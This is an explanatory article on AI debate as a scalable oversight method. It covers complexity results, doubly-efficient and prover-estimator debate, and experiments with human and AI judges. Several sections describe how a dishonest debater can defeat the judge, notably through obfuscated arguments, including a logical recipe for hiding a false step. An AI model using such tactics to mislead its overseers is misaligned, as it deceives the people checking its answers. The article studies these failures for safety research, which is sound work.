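The paper's proof is short and more general. With one debater, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there a statement x that passes the judge's check?" With two, the question becomes "is there a statement x that passes the check for every reply y the opponent could make?" Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". A textbook theorem shows that every PSPACE problem has this form, with a polynomial number of alternations between the two. The answer is yes exactly when the debater arguing for yes can force a win.

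#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes optimal play. It proves that the honest side has a winning strategy, but not that anyone can find it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier theory for mostly ignoring how debaters would learn to play. They also doubt that any AI system, however capable, will solve the hardest PSPACE problems, and they expect AI's advantage over people to come mostly from having learned more about the world.

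The debaters also need unlimited computing power. To say which half of a 2¹⁰⁰-step computation is wrong, Bob has to know the correct state at the midpoint. At a billion steps per second, working that out step by step would take about 20 trillion years.

Finally, the judge has to be right about the last step. Occasional random slips there would do limited damage to a single verdict, because the judge makes only one decisive check. Predictable errors are worse, because a liar can steer the dispute towards them. Wrong verdicts can also do lasting harm when debaters learn from them. For any fixed d above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct learning problems in which debaters with a perfect judge need give only d wrong answers before they have learned enough. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of wrong answers can grow in proportion to d × k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples,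 k wrong labels need add only a little more than k mistakes.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that debaters have unlimited computation. With real systems, an honest debater may be unable to do the computation it needs to win, and a liar can exploit this with an obfuscated argument. If lies win because refuting them takes too much computation, training debaters to win will teach them to lie. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) later addressed the problem of obfuscated arguments for some questions.

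Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest side to win in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge must do far less work than the honest debater. The procedure is "doubly efficient" because it limits the computation both of them need.

#### How the procedure works

The debaters argue about the result of following a fixed set of instructions. In the simplest version, every step has one correct outcome.

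1. Alice follows the instructions and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob follows the same instructions. If his record differs from Alice's, he names one step she got wrong and the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks that one step.

An honest Alice only has to carry out the instructions once, and her record then contains no error for Bob to find. An honest Bob also carries them out once and compares his record with hers. If Alice's final answer is wrong, the records must differ somewhere, and her first entry that differs must be wrong given the entries before it. Bob can find that entry, so the liar gains nothing from extra computing power. For instructions with a million steps, each honest debater does about a million steps of work and the judge checks one.

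The method takes so little work because the questions are restricted. The instructions must be short enough for the debaters to carry out in full, which rules out the extremely long computations that PSPACE allows.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow *cross-examination*, in which each side questions separate copies of its opponent that cannot communicate. With language models, this can be done just by removing earlier messages from the model's context. Without those messages, a copy will have more trouble giving answers consistent with the original's lie.

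#### Where human judgement comes in

Some steps need human judgement. The theory represents this as an *oracle*, which answers one question at a time without anyone having to describe how it reaches its answers.

During training, the debaters predict what people would say about each step, using what they have already learned about human judgement. People answer only the judge's question about the disputed step. In drafting a long contract, for example, every passage has to be right because a misplaced comma can cost millions, but a human rater would see only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is. After training, no person takes part, and the system accepts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

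The paper also covers judgements that vary from person to person. In its example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The debaters must find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest statistically. For one study, Alice says there is a 3/4 chance that a human rater would see a clear flaw.

If Bob accepts that figure, the two sides draw the answer at random. Each picks a random number between 0 and 1, and they keep only the fractional part of the sum. If they pick 0.6 and 0.9, the sum is 1.5 and the result is 0.5. This is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed. Neither side can steer the draw if the other chooses at random. Without the draw, Alice could choose outcomes that each look plausible but are almost impossible in combination, a problem that Irving and colleagues had left unsolved.

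If Bob thinks Alice's estimate of 3/4 is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge asks human raters whether they see a clear flaw. Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to 3/4.

The number of raters needed does not depend on the length of the task. It grows with K², where K measures how strongly the final result can react to small changes in people's answers. But with K = 1, the constants in the written proof still require about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A practical version could presumably use far fewer and accept a weaker guarantee. The guarantee is already modest, since the honest side wins with a probability of at least 60 percent. Holding 101 independent debates and taking the majority verdict would raise that to about 98 percent.

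The paper leaves two large gaps. People must be able to check the whole argument given enough time, although nobody actually does. The theorem also allows for people who disagree, but not for people who are consistently wrong about some questions.

#### Why use two debaters?

A 1992 theorem shows that a polynomial-time judge can verify the answer to any PSPACE problem by questioning a single untrusted system. But the proof requires the whole computation in explicit mathematical form, so it fails if some steps depend on a black box such as human judgement. With a second debater, the judge can verify computations that include such steps.

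Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that this solution requires the two systems to be equally capable and one of them to be truthful. They show that a single system is enough when the final result would stay the same even with a small share of wrong human answers. Suppose up to 5 percent of the answers can be wrong without changing the result. To change it, a system must then falsify more than 5 percent of them, and a judge who checks 60 answers at random has at least a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. The full procedure also makes the system prove that it asked the right questions.

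This assumption is reasonable for a survey of many opinions but not for the contract, where one wrong clause can change the result. When the result depends on every answer being right, a judge facing a single system may have to check them all, so a second debater who can point to the error is more useful.

### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by the number of bits the judge reads. A yes-or-no question about an n-bit input can be written as a function f that gives the right answer for each input. The *debate query complexity* of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the input or the debate, for the honest side to always win under some debate procedure. The debate can be any length, because only the bits the judge reads count.

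The main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

According to the theorem, the two sides are the same set of functions. The left side is PSPACE, with the algorithm also allowed to use notes of polynomial length that are the same for every input of a given length. The right side is the set of functions for which the amount the judge reads grows at most in proportion to log n. So if an efficient judge can settle a problem by reading a whole debate, a judge can also settle it by reading only a tiny part of one.

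The proof applies the three-step procedure to the judge. Alice writes out every step the original judge would have taken, Bob points to an error, and a new judge checks only that step. In the other direction, a judge who reads so few bits can only ever look in a polynomial number of places, so the debaters can leave out everything else. The judge's behaviour then fits in a table, which serves as the notes.

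#### An example with 1,024 bits

Suppose the question is whether a string of 1,024 bits contains an odd number of 1s. A judge working alone has to read every bit, since changing any one of them changes the answer.

In the debate, Alice writes down the running result after each bit from the second onwards, 1,023 entries in all. Suppose she claims that the first 300 bits and the first 301 bits both contain an even number of 1s, although bit 301 is a 1. Bob gives the position of the faulty entry, which takes 10 bits because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The judge reads these 10 bits, the faulty entry, the entry before it and bit 301 of the input, 13 bits in total, and rules against Alice.

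The paper proves the general version of this bound. If a circuit of s simple two-input gates computes f, then

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(s) + 3.

It also proves that the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits if the answer depends on every bit of the input. The minimum for this example is therefore between 10 and 13 bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read hardly helps, since a judge who is right two thirds of the time must still read about log₂(n) − 3 bits.

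#### What this means for reading time

For an input of n = 1 million bits, the formula above gives a bound of 23 bits read if the original judge's circuit has n gates, about 43 if it has n² gates, and about 63 if it has n³. These numbers are all very small next to a million, but they show that the paper's conclusion that such an input needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem, is too optimistic as a general rule. The theorem limits how fast the number of bits read grows, but does not fix the exact number.

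Most of those bits only identify where the judge should look. In the 1,024-bit example, ten of the 13 bits are Bob's page reference, and the judge assesses the other three. A longer argument requires a longer reference, but the judge has no more to assess. If a person needs five minutes to assess one step, checking all 1,024 steps of an argument would take about 85 hours, while checking one disputed step would take five minutes, however long the argument is.

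The calculation does not count the work of the debaters, who again have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could read as little with limited debaters, when the disputed step depends on human values, or in debates between actual language models. A bit is also a poor measure of human effort, since a one-word answer can depend on a page of text.

### Where ordinary argument differs

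Irving and colleagues present their results about computation only as analogies. Narrowing a dispute works if a wrong conclusion always means that some step is wrong, and if the judge can recognise the wrong step by looking at it alone. Arguments in ordinary language can fail to meet both conditions.

#### Vague steps

Suppose Alice argues that £1,024 is a reasonable charge for cleaning a small flat. She says that £1 is reasonable and that adding £1 never makes a reasonable charge unreasonable. Bob can halve this chain of steps ten times, but he will be left with a single step such as "if £212 is reasonable, so is £213". The judge will accept that step, and Bob will lose even though Alice's conclusion is absurd. Philosophers call this the *sorites paradox*, and it arises with any word that has no sharp boundary.

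Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its stated confidence is too high. This helps a little. If each of the 1,023 steps independently has a 99.9 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 36 percent. But Alice can claim 99.99 percent for each step, which would raise the overall chance to 90 percent. The dispute then depends on a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point, which no human judge can assess.

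Doubly-efficient debate has the same limitation. In an argument like Alice's, tiny changes in each judgement can add up to a large change in the result, so K can be as large as the number of steps. The number of human answers then grows with the square of the number of steps, so checking every step would be less work.

#### Missing context

In a computation, the judge can check a step because each step depends on a short, known list of earlier entries. The judge needed only three bits to find the error in Alice's count.

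In a contract, the list has no clear end. Suppose clause 14 lets a customer withdraw after a "material delay", and the debaters have narrowed their dispute to whether three weeks is long enough. A judge who sees only clause 14 might well say yes, but the answer is no if page 3 defines a material delay as more than 30 days. Bob can quote page 3, but Alice may reply that an amendment changed the definition, and neither side can easily prove that nothing else in the contract matters. A sensible rule lets each side add passages to the disputed step, although the judge then has more to read.

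Context matters even if each step makes sense alone. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. The theorem still holds for such a judge, but they think people might make more mistakes without the full context.

#### Unfamiliar concepts

The judge may also not know what the disputed step means. Irving and colleagues describe a proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters reduce to one short inference. Both accept that any free functor is left adjoint to a forgetful functor, that only one forgetful functor exists, and that it has only one left adjoint, but Alice denies that there is only one free functor. A judge can see that she is wrong without knowing what a functor is. This works because mathematicians use each term in one fixed sense. In a dispute about whether a policy is "fair", the word may change meaning between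 steps, and a judge who checks only the form of the argument will miss it. Irving and colleagues expected even the mathematical example to leave readers uneasy.

#### Conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence

Many conclusions depend on a large body of evidence, no single part of which is decisive. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider a claim that is true if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice lists two thirds of the papers as correct and supporting the claim. If the true share is half or less, at least a quarter of the papers on her list do not belong there. Bob does not need to know which ones, because he can pick a paper from the list at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a false entry. After ten independent picks, the chance of finding at least one is at least 94 percent.

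If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one false entry is enough to overturn her majority, but Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win by showing that her conclusion depends too heavily on individual papers. They argue that people should distrust such arguments anyway when each piece of evidence needs a fuzzy human judgement.

Under this rule, Bob does not have to find the false part himself, as he does in the 2018 procedure, but the debate has to be repeated. If the debaters have to break each paper's claims down in the same way, through five levels in all, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim can fall to 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. The debaters would then need about 3,000 debates for a 95 percent chance of catching the lie. That is still far fewer than the 9.5 billion claims at the bottom of the tree if each claim splits into 99 parts.

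## When comparing arguments cannot settle the question

Recursive debate works only if a debater can point to the false part of an argument. Sometimes neither debater can find it, even though both know the conclusion is wrong. Comparing arguments also fails if both debaters make the same mistake, if both answers are wrong, or if the question has no settled answer.

### What human debaters ran into

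*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate with people as both debaters and judges. The debaters argued over physics problems, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. The researchers wanted judges who reasoned well but knew little physics, so they accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

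Dishonest debaters found several ways to avoid defeat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters dodged questions, so the new rules made each side state separate claims and sent one disputed claim to the next round. Others made claims that were each true but misleading together, so the researchers let opponents dispute whether the claims supported the answer.

*Cross-examination* was the remedy for ambiguity. A debater might say that the ball "moves faster" and later claim to have meant its speed or its number of turns per second, whichever suited the argument. The opponent can question a copy of an AI debater, as in doubly-efficient debate. The copy dates from the moment the debater made the statement, so it doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent is now attacking. A dishonest debater must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent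 something definite to attack, or risk contradicting itself. Human debaters can't be copied, so one substitute was a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

These rules did not stop obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater knows where the false step is. Cross-examination exposes a debater that changes its answers to protect a weak point. A debater that doesn't know which point is weak has no reason to do this, and its copies can defend every step consistently.

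#### A recipe for hiding a flaw

Barnes and Christiano show how to build such an argument in formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim F. It picks another statement, A, which has an even chance of being true as far as either debater can tell. It then asserts two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, F is true.

Together, the two assertions imply F. If A is true, the second assertion is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false and the second is true, because an "if" statement counts as true in logic when its condition is false. So exactly one assertion is false, and neither debater can tell which.

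The debater can split each assertion again in the same way, using a new statement each time. This gives four assertions, and still only one is false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024, and the honest debater can say only that each has about a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong.

In the physics debates, the dishonest side chose subclaims that looked relevant, would probably be true if its answer were right, and had about an even chance of being true otherwise. After many such choices, it was either defending something true or had enough false assumptions to support almost any answer.

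Honest arguments looked much the same. The researchers mapped two of them, and found about 30 claims in each after writing out less than half of the argument. At the ends of the branches, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100 percent against 96. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which is hard for someone who knows little physics.

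The post gives examples of the tactic but does not report how often it won. Barnes said they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The evidence therefore shows that capable people can make these arguments, but not how common they would be in debates between AI systems.

### The factoring example

A simpler case uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose Alice claims that it has no factors apart from 1 and itself. If it had others, at least one would be no larger than its square root, so she only needs to rule out the numbers from 2 up to that root. She divides them into 1,000 ranges, each about equally likely to contain a factor, and says that none does. She is right about 999 ranges and wrong about one.

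Bob can show that her conclusion is false. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. This test does not require finding the factors 3 and 5. A computer can quickly run a similar test on a 617-digit number.

But Bob can't learn from the test which range is the false one. To find out, he would have to come close to factoring the number, and no known method can do that with a feasible amount of computation. If the judge could search one randomly chosen range completely, the search would expose Alice once in 1,000 debates. However, each range is still far too large to search, so Alice would have to split it again, and another split into 1,000 parts would cut the chance to one in a million.

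#### What the critic's failure tells the judge

A judge might accept any argument in which the critic cannot name an error. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge starts out 50 percent confident that it is sound. If it is unsound, one step is false, and the critic can find it only by checking steps at random.

| Steps the critic checks | Chance of missing the false step | Judge's confidence if the critic finds nothing |
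|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 90% | 52.6% |
| 500 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 950 | 5% | 95.2% |

The critic's failure to find an error becomes strong evidence only after it has checked almost everything. If the critic could recognise the faulty part and would find a real error 90 percent of the time, its failure to find one would raise the judge's confidence to 91 percent. As with the judge's own checks, the strength of the evidence depends on the chance of exposing an error if there is one.

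The opposite rule is to reject an argument whenever the critic insists it contains an error somewhere. This would stop Alice, but it would also let a dishonest critic defeat any sound argument. Bob's evidence relies on a proof that the primality test works. Alice could make the same complaint about that proof as Bob makes about her argument, saying that her argument shows the number is prime, so some step of the proof must be false, although she can't say which.

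Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example itself would fool a judge. Bob could explain that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence that there isn't one. Barnes and Christiano could see no such difference in the physics debates. Mathematicians have also sometimes believed false proofs for years.

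#### What the judge can still do

The warning sign that comparing arguments may not work is a long argument in which every step must be true, and a critic who rejects the conclusion but gives each step about the same small chance of being wrong. If the argument is short enough, the debaters can write it out in full and have every step checked. That may be impossible for an answer an AI system reached by a shortcut. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a computation may be short in a form AI systems can judge but far too long to produce in a form people can judge.

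The judge can also ask for a different argument whose conclusion would survive a few errors. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust debate only for arguments small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that the conclusion is wrong only if the argument has many flaws. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

Another option is to test the critic by planting errors in copies of the argument. If the critic finds 45 out of 50 planted errors, its failure to find one in the original is evidence that the original has none, perhaps enough to support the 91 percent figure above. But a planted error may be easier to find than one in an argument designed to hide it, so that figure is optimistic.

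### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate*, in which the critic doesn't have to find the false step. The prover splits claims into smaller ones, and the critic, called the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the claim in dispute is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
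3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities decides which subclaims count as true for now. An agreed rule, such as "all must be true", turns these into a result for the larger claim.
5. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers.
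6. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and they repeat the process. At the last level, the judge decides the claim and the score depends on that decision.

Alice's reward in each round is

w × g × (m − p),

where p is Bob's earlier probability and m is 1 if the draw, or finally the judge, makes the claim true and 0 otherwise. The value of g is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The weight w grows from round to round. At the start, Alice also receives a small reward if a draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer, which is what makes it worth her while to answer correctly.

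#### Why Bob need not find the flaw

Suppose Alice again says that RSA-2048 has no factors, but now splits the numbers into ten ranges at a time. Bob has run the primality test, so he gives her claim a probability of 0. He says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and that each is equally likely to contain it. Every draw then makes one subclaim false, which agrees with his probability of 0, so Alice gains nothing.

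She picks a range, to which Bob has given a 90 percent chance of containing no factor. After two more splits, the disputed range is one of 1,000, and he gives it a 99.9 percent chance. Suppose the judge can check a range of this size. If Alice says that Bob's figure is too low, she gains 0.001 in 99.9 percent of cases and loses 0.999 in the rest. Her average gain is

0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.

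Saying "too high" also gives an average of zero. Alice cannot tell the false range from the others, so she gains nothing from her lie, even though neither debater ever finds the factor.

The general proof uses the same idea. Bob's probabilities don't have to be correct as long as Alice cannot tell them apart from the truth. The proof shows that Bob can always produce such probabilities with a limited amount of extra computation, by starting with equal probabilities and correcting them wherever Alice could detect an error. But making these corrections requires the true answers, so nobody can run the procedure, and training would have to find a good Bob some other way.

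The limit on Bob's extra work also grows quickly with q, the number of subclaims per split, because it includes the factor 2³ᑫ, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The procedure therefore suits arguments that split into only a few subclaims at a time.

#### What stability demands

An honest Alice needs protection from a Bob who doubts everything. Suppose her claim is true and she splits it into ten subclaims that must all be true. A dishonest Bob gives the claim a probability of 0 and says that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. He gave the same estimates when she was lying. He is wrong by 100 percentage points about the main claim, but by only 10 about each subclaim. After two more such splits he is wrong by only a tenth of a point, so the judge's final decision penalizes him very little.

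The *stability condition* excludes such arguments. A split is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities change the main claim's probability by at most ρ × ε. When ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10. In the earlier example, where two thirds of the papers support a claim and a majority is enough, ρ is only 4, so Bob would have to be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about some of the papers to make the claim look certainly false.

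The weight on Alice's reward grows by a factor of ρ each round. If her argument is stable, her gain when Bob finally has to give a true estimate, or when the judge decides, outweighs her earlier losses. An overseer could set ρ to 1,000 to admit more fragile arguments, but that would make the reward for honesty so small that training would need an enormous number of debates to detect it.

#### Arguments outside the guarantee

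A single error can make a long proof, a contract or a computer program fail, so arguments about them often aren't stable. Even Bob's honest proof that the primality test works may fall outside the guarantee, since every step has to be right. In these cases the procedure doesn't reward Alice for lying, but it may not reward her for telling the truth either. The problem from 2020 remains open for fragile arguments, because the judge still can't accept the honest ones without a way to tell them from the obfuscated ones.

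Alice can sometimes make an argument more stable by supporting each point with several independent pieces of evidence and relying on the majority. The judge then has to know that the evidence is independent, which can be as hard to establish as the original claim.

Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim in her own argument. Even a reliable intuition doesn't qualify if she cannot break it into answerable parts. Like doubly-efficient debate, the procedure cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes consistently.

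Finally, the guarantee applies to the average over many questions. If there are d levels and each condition fails on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions, successful training produces a prover that is right on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions. For 95 percent accuracy with five levels and ρ = 4, each condition can fail on only about one question in 400,000, which is a very strict requirement for arguments in ordinary language.

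### Tests and criticism since 2025

Guan and Hou (2026) describe their experiment in *When Debate Fails* as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used questions about long stories from QuALITY, with copies of a small Llama model as prover and estimator. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, decided the final claims.

The estimator trained on every round of debates to bring its probabilities closer to those decisions, and the prover trained on every fifth round. Neither clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. The main experiment used 1 billion parameters, and versions with 3 billion and 8 billion did not learn reliably either.

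In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent at every level, although it could read the story. With subclaims and estimates like these, the prover's reward depends mostly on chance.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, not just a matter of scale, because a reward that favours honesty in theory may be too noisy for a model to learn from. Their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The models were very small by 2026 standards, the debates were shallow, and none of the arguments were designed to hide a flaw. Guan and Hou say the result does not refute the procedure, but it does show that the theoretical rewards are not enough to make small models learn it.

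In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a theoretical alternative in which Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to individual errors. It covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for each question separately. Bob also has one good strategy whatever Alice does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob is guaranteed only that some winning strategy exists against each dishonest Alice, and that strategy may depend on hers in complicated ways. Training should therefore be easier with the new procedure, though this is still a prediction.

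Fragile arguments still lose under the new procedure. If the limit on sensitivity is 10, Alice loses as soon as she splits her claim about factors into 1,000 ranges that must all be free of factors. An honest debater who presented a 1,000-step proof in the same way would also lose.

Li and colleagues also prove that no procedure of this kind can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking people for answers. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 separate human judgements that must all be favourable, the judge and an honest Bob must together obtain at least 900 of them for the verdict to have a 95 percent chance of being right, whether or not the conclusion holds. To do better, a procedure would need to use information about how people reach their judgements, or use what the debaters can work out for themselves.

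### When both debaters make the same mistake

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a footbridge can carry a maintenance vehicle. One says the vehicle weighs 9 tonnes and the other says 11. Both calculate the bridge's limit as 10 tonnes because they assume the wrong grade of steel. The real limit is 7 tonnes. The judge finds a certificate showing that the vehicle weighs 9 tonnes and rules that the bridge is safe. The judge has settled the dispute about the weight correctly but reached a dangerous conclusion, because both debaters got the limit wrong.

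The debate would not have alerted the judge, because neither side disputed the limit. Prover-estimator debate has the same weakness, since an estimator that shares the prover's mistake will give the false claim a high probability.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the overlap matters. Each debater is wrong about a basic fact 10 percent of the time, and whenever both are wrong, they give the same wrong figure.

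| | Independent mistakes | 80% of one debater's mistakes shared by the other |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 88% |
| Only one wrong, so they disagree | 18% | 4% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 8% |
| Chance that an agreed figure is wrong | 1.2% | 8.3% |

When the debaters share mistakes, they disagree less often, so the debate looks cleaner to the judge. But the facts they agree on are about seven times as likely to be wrong.

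The available measurements suggest that the second column is closer to reality. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a high correlation between models' forecasting errors, which did not fall when questions whose answers the models might have seen in training were removed. If three forecasters make errors of the same typical size with the average correlation found there, 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the spread of the errors by only 8 percent. At a correlation of 0.2, which is normal for people, the reduction would be 32 percent.

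Choosing debaters from different companies helps somewhat, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models' errors are more correlated when the models have the same developer or underlying architecture. But more accurate models also share more errors, so an overseer who wants debaters that are both strong and independent may have to compromise.

The judge can also list the claims that both sides accept and ask which of them would change the verdict if false. In the bridge debate, the list would include the 10-tonne limit. The judge could check that figure with an engineer, the builder's records or a load test, any of which would be better evidence than a third model's opinion. If no outside check is possible, the judge can at least say that the verdict depends on an unchecked figure.

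### When both answers are wrong

The judge of a debate between two answers decides which is better, and the better one may still be wrong. Barnes and Christiano deliberately asked their judges which answer was better because whether a statement is true can be ambiguous, as with "The King of France is bald" when France has no king. This avoids many disputes about wording, but the judge cannot reject both answers.

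Suppose the question is again how many primes there are from 1 to 16. Alice says seven and lists 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13. Bob says eight and lists 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 15. Alice points out that 1 is not a prime and that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob points out that 9 is 3 × 3. The answer is six, so both are wrong, but a judge who has to choose between them will pick Alice because she made fewer mistakes and her count is closer.

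The judge would notice that both sides' objections succeed. Sound objections cannot defeat a right answer, so both answers must be wrong. Here the judge can remove the false entries, which leaves the same six numbers on both lists. In a harder dispute, the objections may rule out both answers without revealing the right one. If both answers are wrong but only one debater notices the other's mistake, the judge sees what looks like an ordinary win.

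A judge cannot choose the right answer when both sides are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 percent of questions correctly, and both are wrong on the same 30 percent. Even a judge who always chooses the better answer can be right at most 70 percent of the time. This limit does not appear in many debate experiments, including those on disagreement resolution, because one side always starts with the right answer.

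A proposer-critic debate avoids the forced choice, since the critic can reject an answer without defending another. In a debate between two answers, the rules can let the judge choose "neither" and ask both sides for new answers. If the rules allow only two choices, the judge should report the result as "Alice's answer is better than Bob's", so that nobody takes it to mean that her answer, seven primes, is correct.

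### When the question has no settled answer

#### Disputes about values

Suppose a town can afford either a flood wall or a clinic, and two AI debaters disagree about which to build. Both accept that over 20 years the wall would keep 40 homes from flooding and the clinic would prevent 10 serious illnesses. More evidence about floods or illness won't settle the disagreement, because the debaters already agree on what each project would do.

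The judge can recognise such a dispute by asking each side what it would conclude if all the other side's factual claims were true. If neither changes its answer, the disagreement is probably about what matters, though it may also be about what the question means. When physics problems were unclear, Barnes and Christiano had someone who had not seen the debate explain what the question meant. Someone in that role could also say whether "better for the town" includes people who live outside it.

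The judge can then work out that the wall is better if preventing one flooded home is worth more than a quarter (10 ÷ 40) as much as preventing one serious illness. The residents or their council can decide whether it is, whereas a judge who simply picked the more persuasive side would be setting the town's priorities for them.

Facts and values are often harder to separate. A reader of *Debate update* objected that the most bitter disputes are between whole worldviews. People on each side justify their beliefs with other beliefs that their opponents reject, so the two sides will never agree on every step of a proof. Another reader replied that every argument starts from assumptions nobody has proved. Both points seem right, so a debate can reveal the assumptions that divide two sides without giving the judge a neutral way to choose between them.

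#### Facts nobody has

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a new roofing material will last 50 years, when the oldest sample is five years old. One says it will, citing tests that speed up ageing with heat and ultraviolet light. The other says it won't, because a similar material failed after 30 years. This dispute has a factual answer, unlike the one about the town, but nobody can check it yet.

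The judge would notice that both sides rely on indirect evidence and that neither can name an existing observation that would settle the matter. The judge can still give a probability and say what would change it, such as cracks in the oldest samples after ten years. For someone who has to choose a roof now, that probability is more useful than a verdict on which side won.

Asking for a winner can also encourage overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano describe a claim that really has a 98 percent chance of being true, where an honest debater says 98 percent and a dishonest one says 99.99 percent. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what actually happened, the dishonest debater wins 98 percent of the time. They therefore gave debaters a logarithmic score, like the one described earlier for judges. The expected scores are

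honest: 0.98 × ln(0.98) + 0.02 × ln(0.02) ≈ −0.10

dishonest: 0.98 × ln(0.9999) + 0.02 × ln(0.0001) ≈ −0.18.

The honest debater now does better on average, even though it still gets the lower score in 98 percent of cases. For the roof, nobody could calculate the scores until the material had failed or lasted 50 years.

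## Choosing and testing the judge

A good debate can still end in the wrong verdict if the judge misreads it. The judge may be a person, an AI model or a panel. In 2026, Carro and colleagues tried all three on the same set of debates and concluded that debate helped people but mostly failed to help AI models. But the AI models knew far more about the questions beforehand, so their results are hard to compare with people's.

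### People and AI models on the same debates

The experiment used 100 pairs of opposed statements, ten on each of ten little-known technologies. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued each pair for three rounds, in speeches of at most 100 words. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned these flights and so held back an existing market. The false statement was that the government supported early research and lost interest after deciding the flights were not viable.

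Carro and colleagues analysed the answers of 507 people recruited online. Each person chose a statement, took part in one debate or consultancy session, and then chose again. Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant gain. Among the 80 people who heard a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

These figures don't establish that debate works better than consultancy. A significant gain in one group and no gain in the other doesn't mean that the difference between the groups is significant, and Carro and colleagues report no direct test of that difference for people. A rough calculation from their figures puts final accuracy 8.9 points higher after debate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −6 to +24. The gain was about 19 points larger with debate, with an interval from about 2 to 36. But the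 debate group started 10 points lower, and a group that starts below 50 percent would improve on average by guessing at random. Final accuracy after debate was also modest. Of the 92 people, 53 were right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time.

The changes of mind are more informative. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. All the AI judges in the table gave their opinion before the debate, without being told what to believe.

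| Judge and procedure | Accuracy before and after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% → 57.6% | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% → 48.8% | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% → 90.4% | 2 of 168 (1%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% → 96.0% | 0 of 184 (0%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
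| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% → 91.3% | 11 of 180 (6%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% → 84.9% | 11 of 171 (6%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% → 79.0% | 17 of 162 (10%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |
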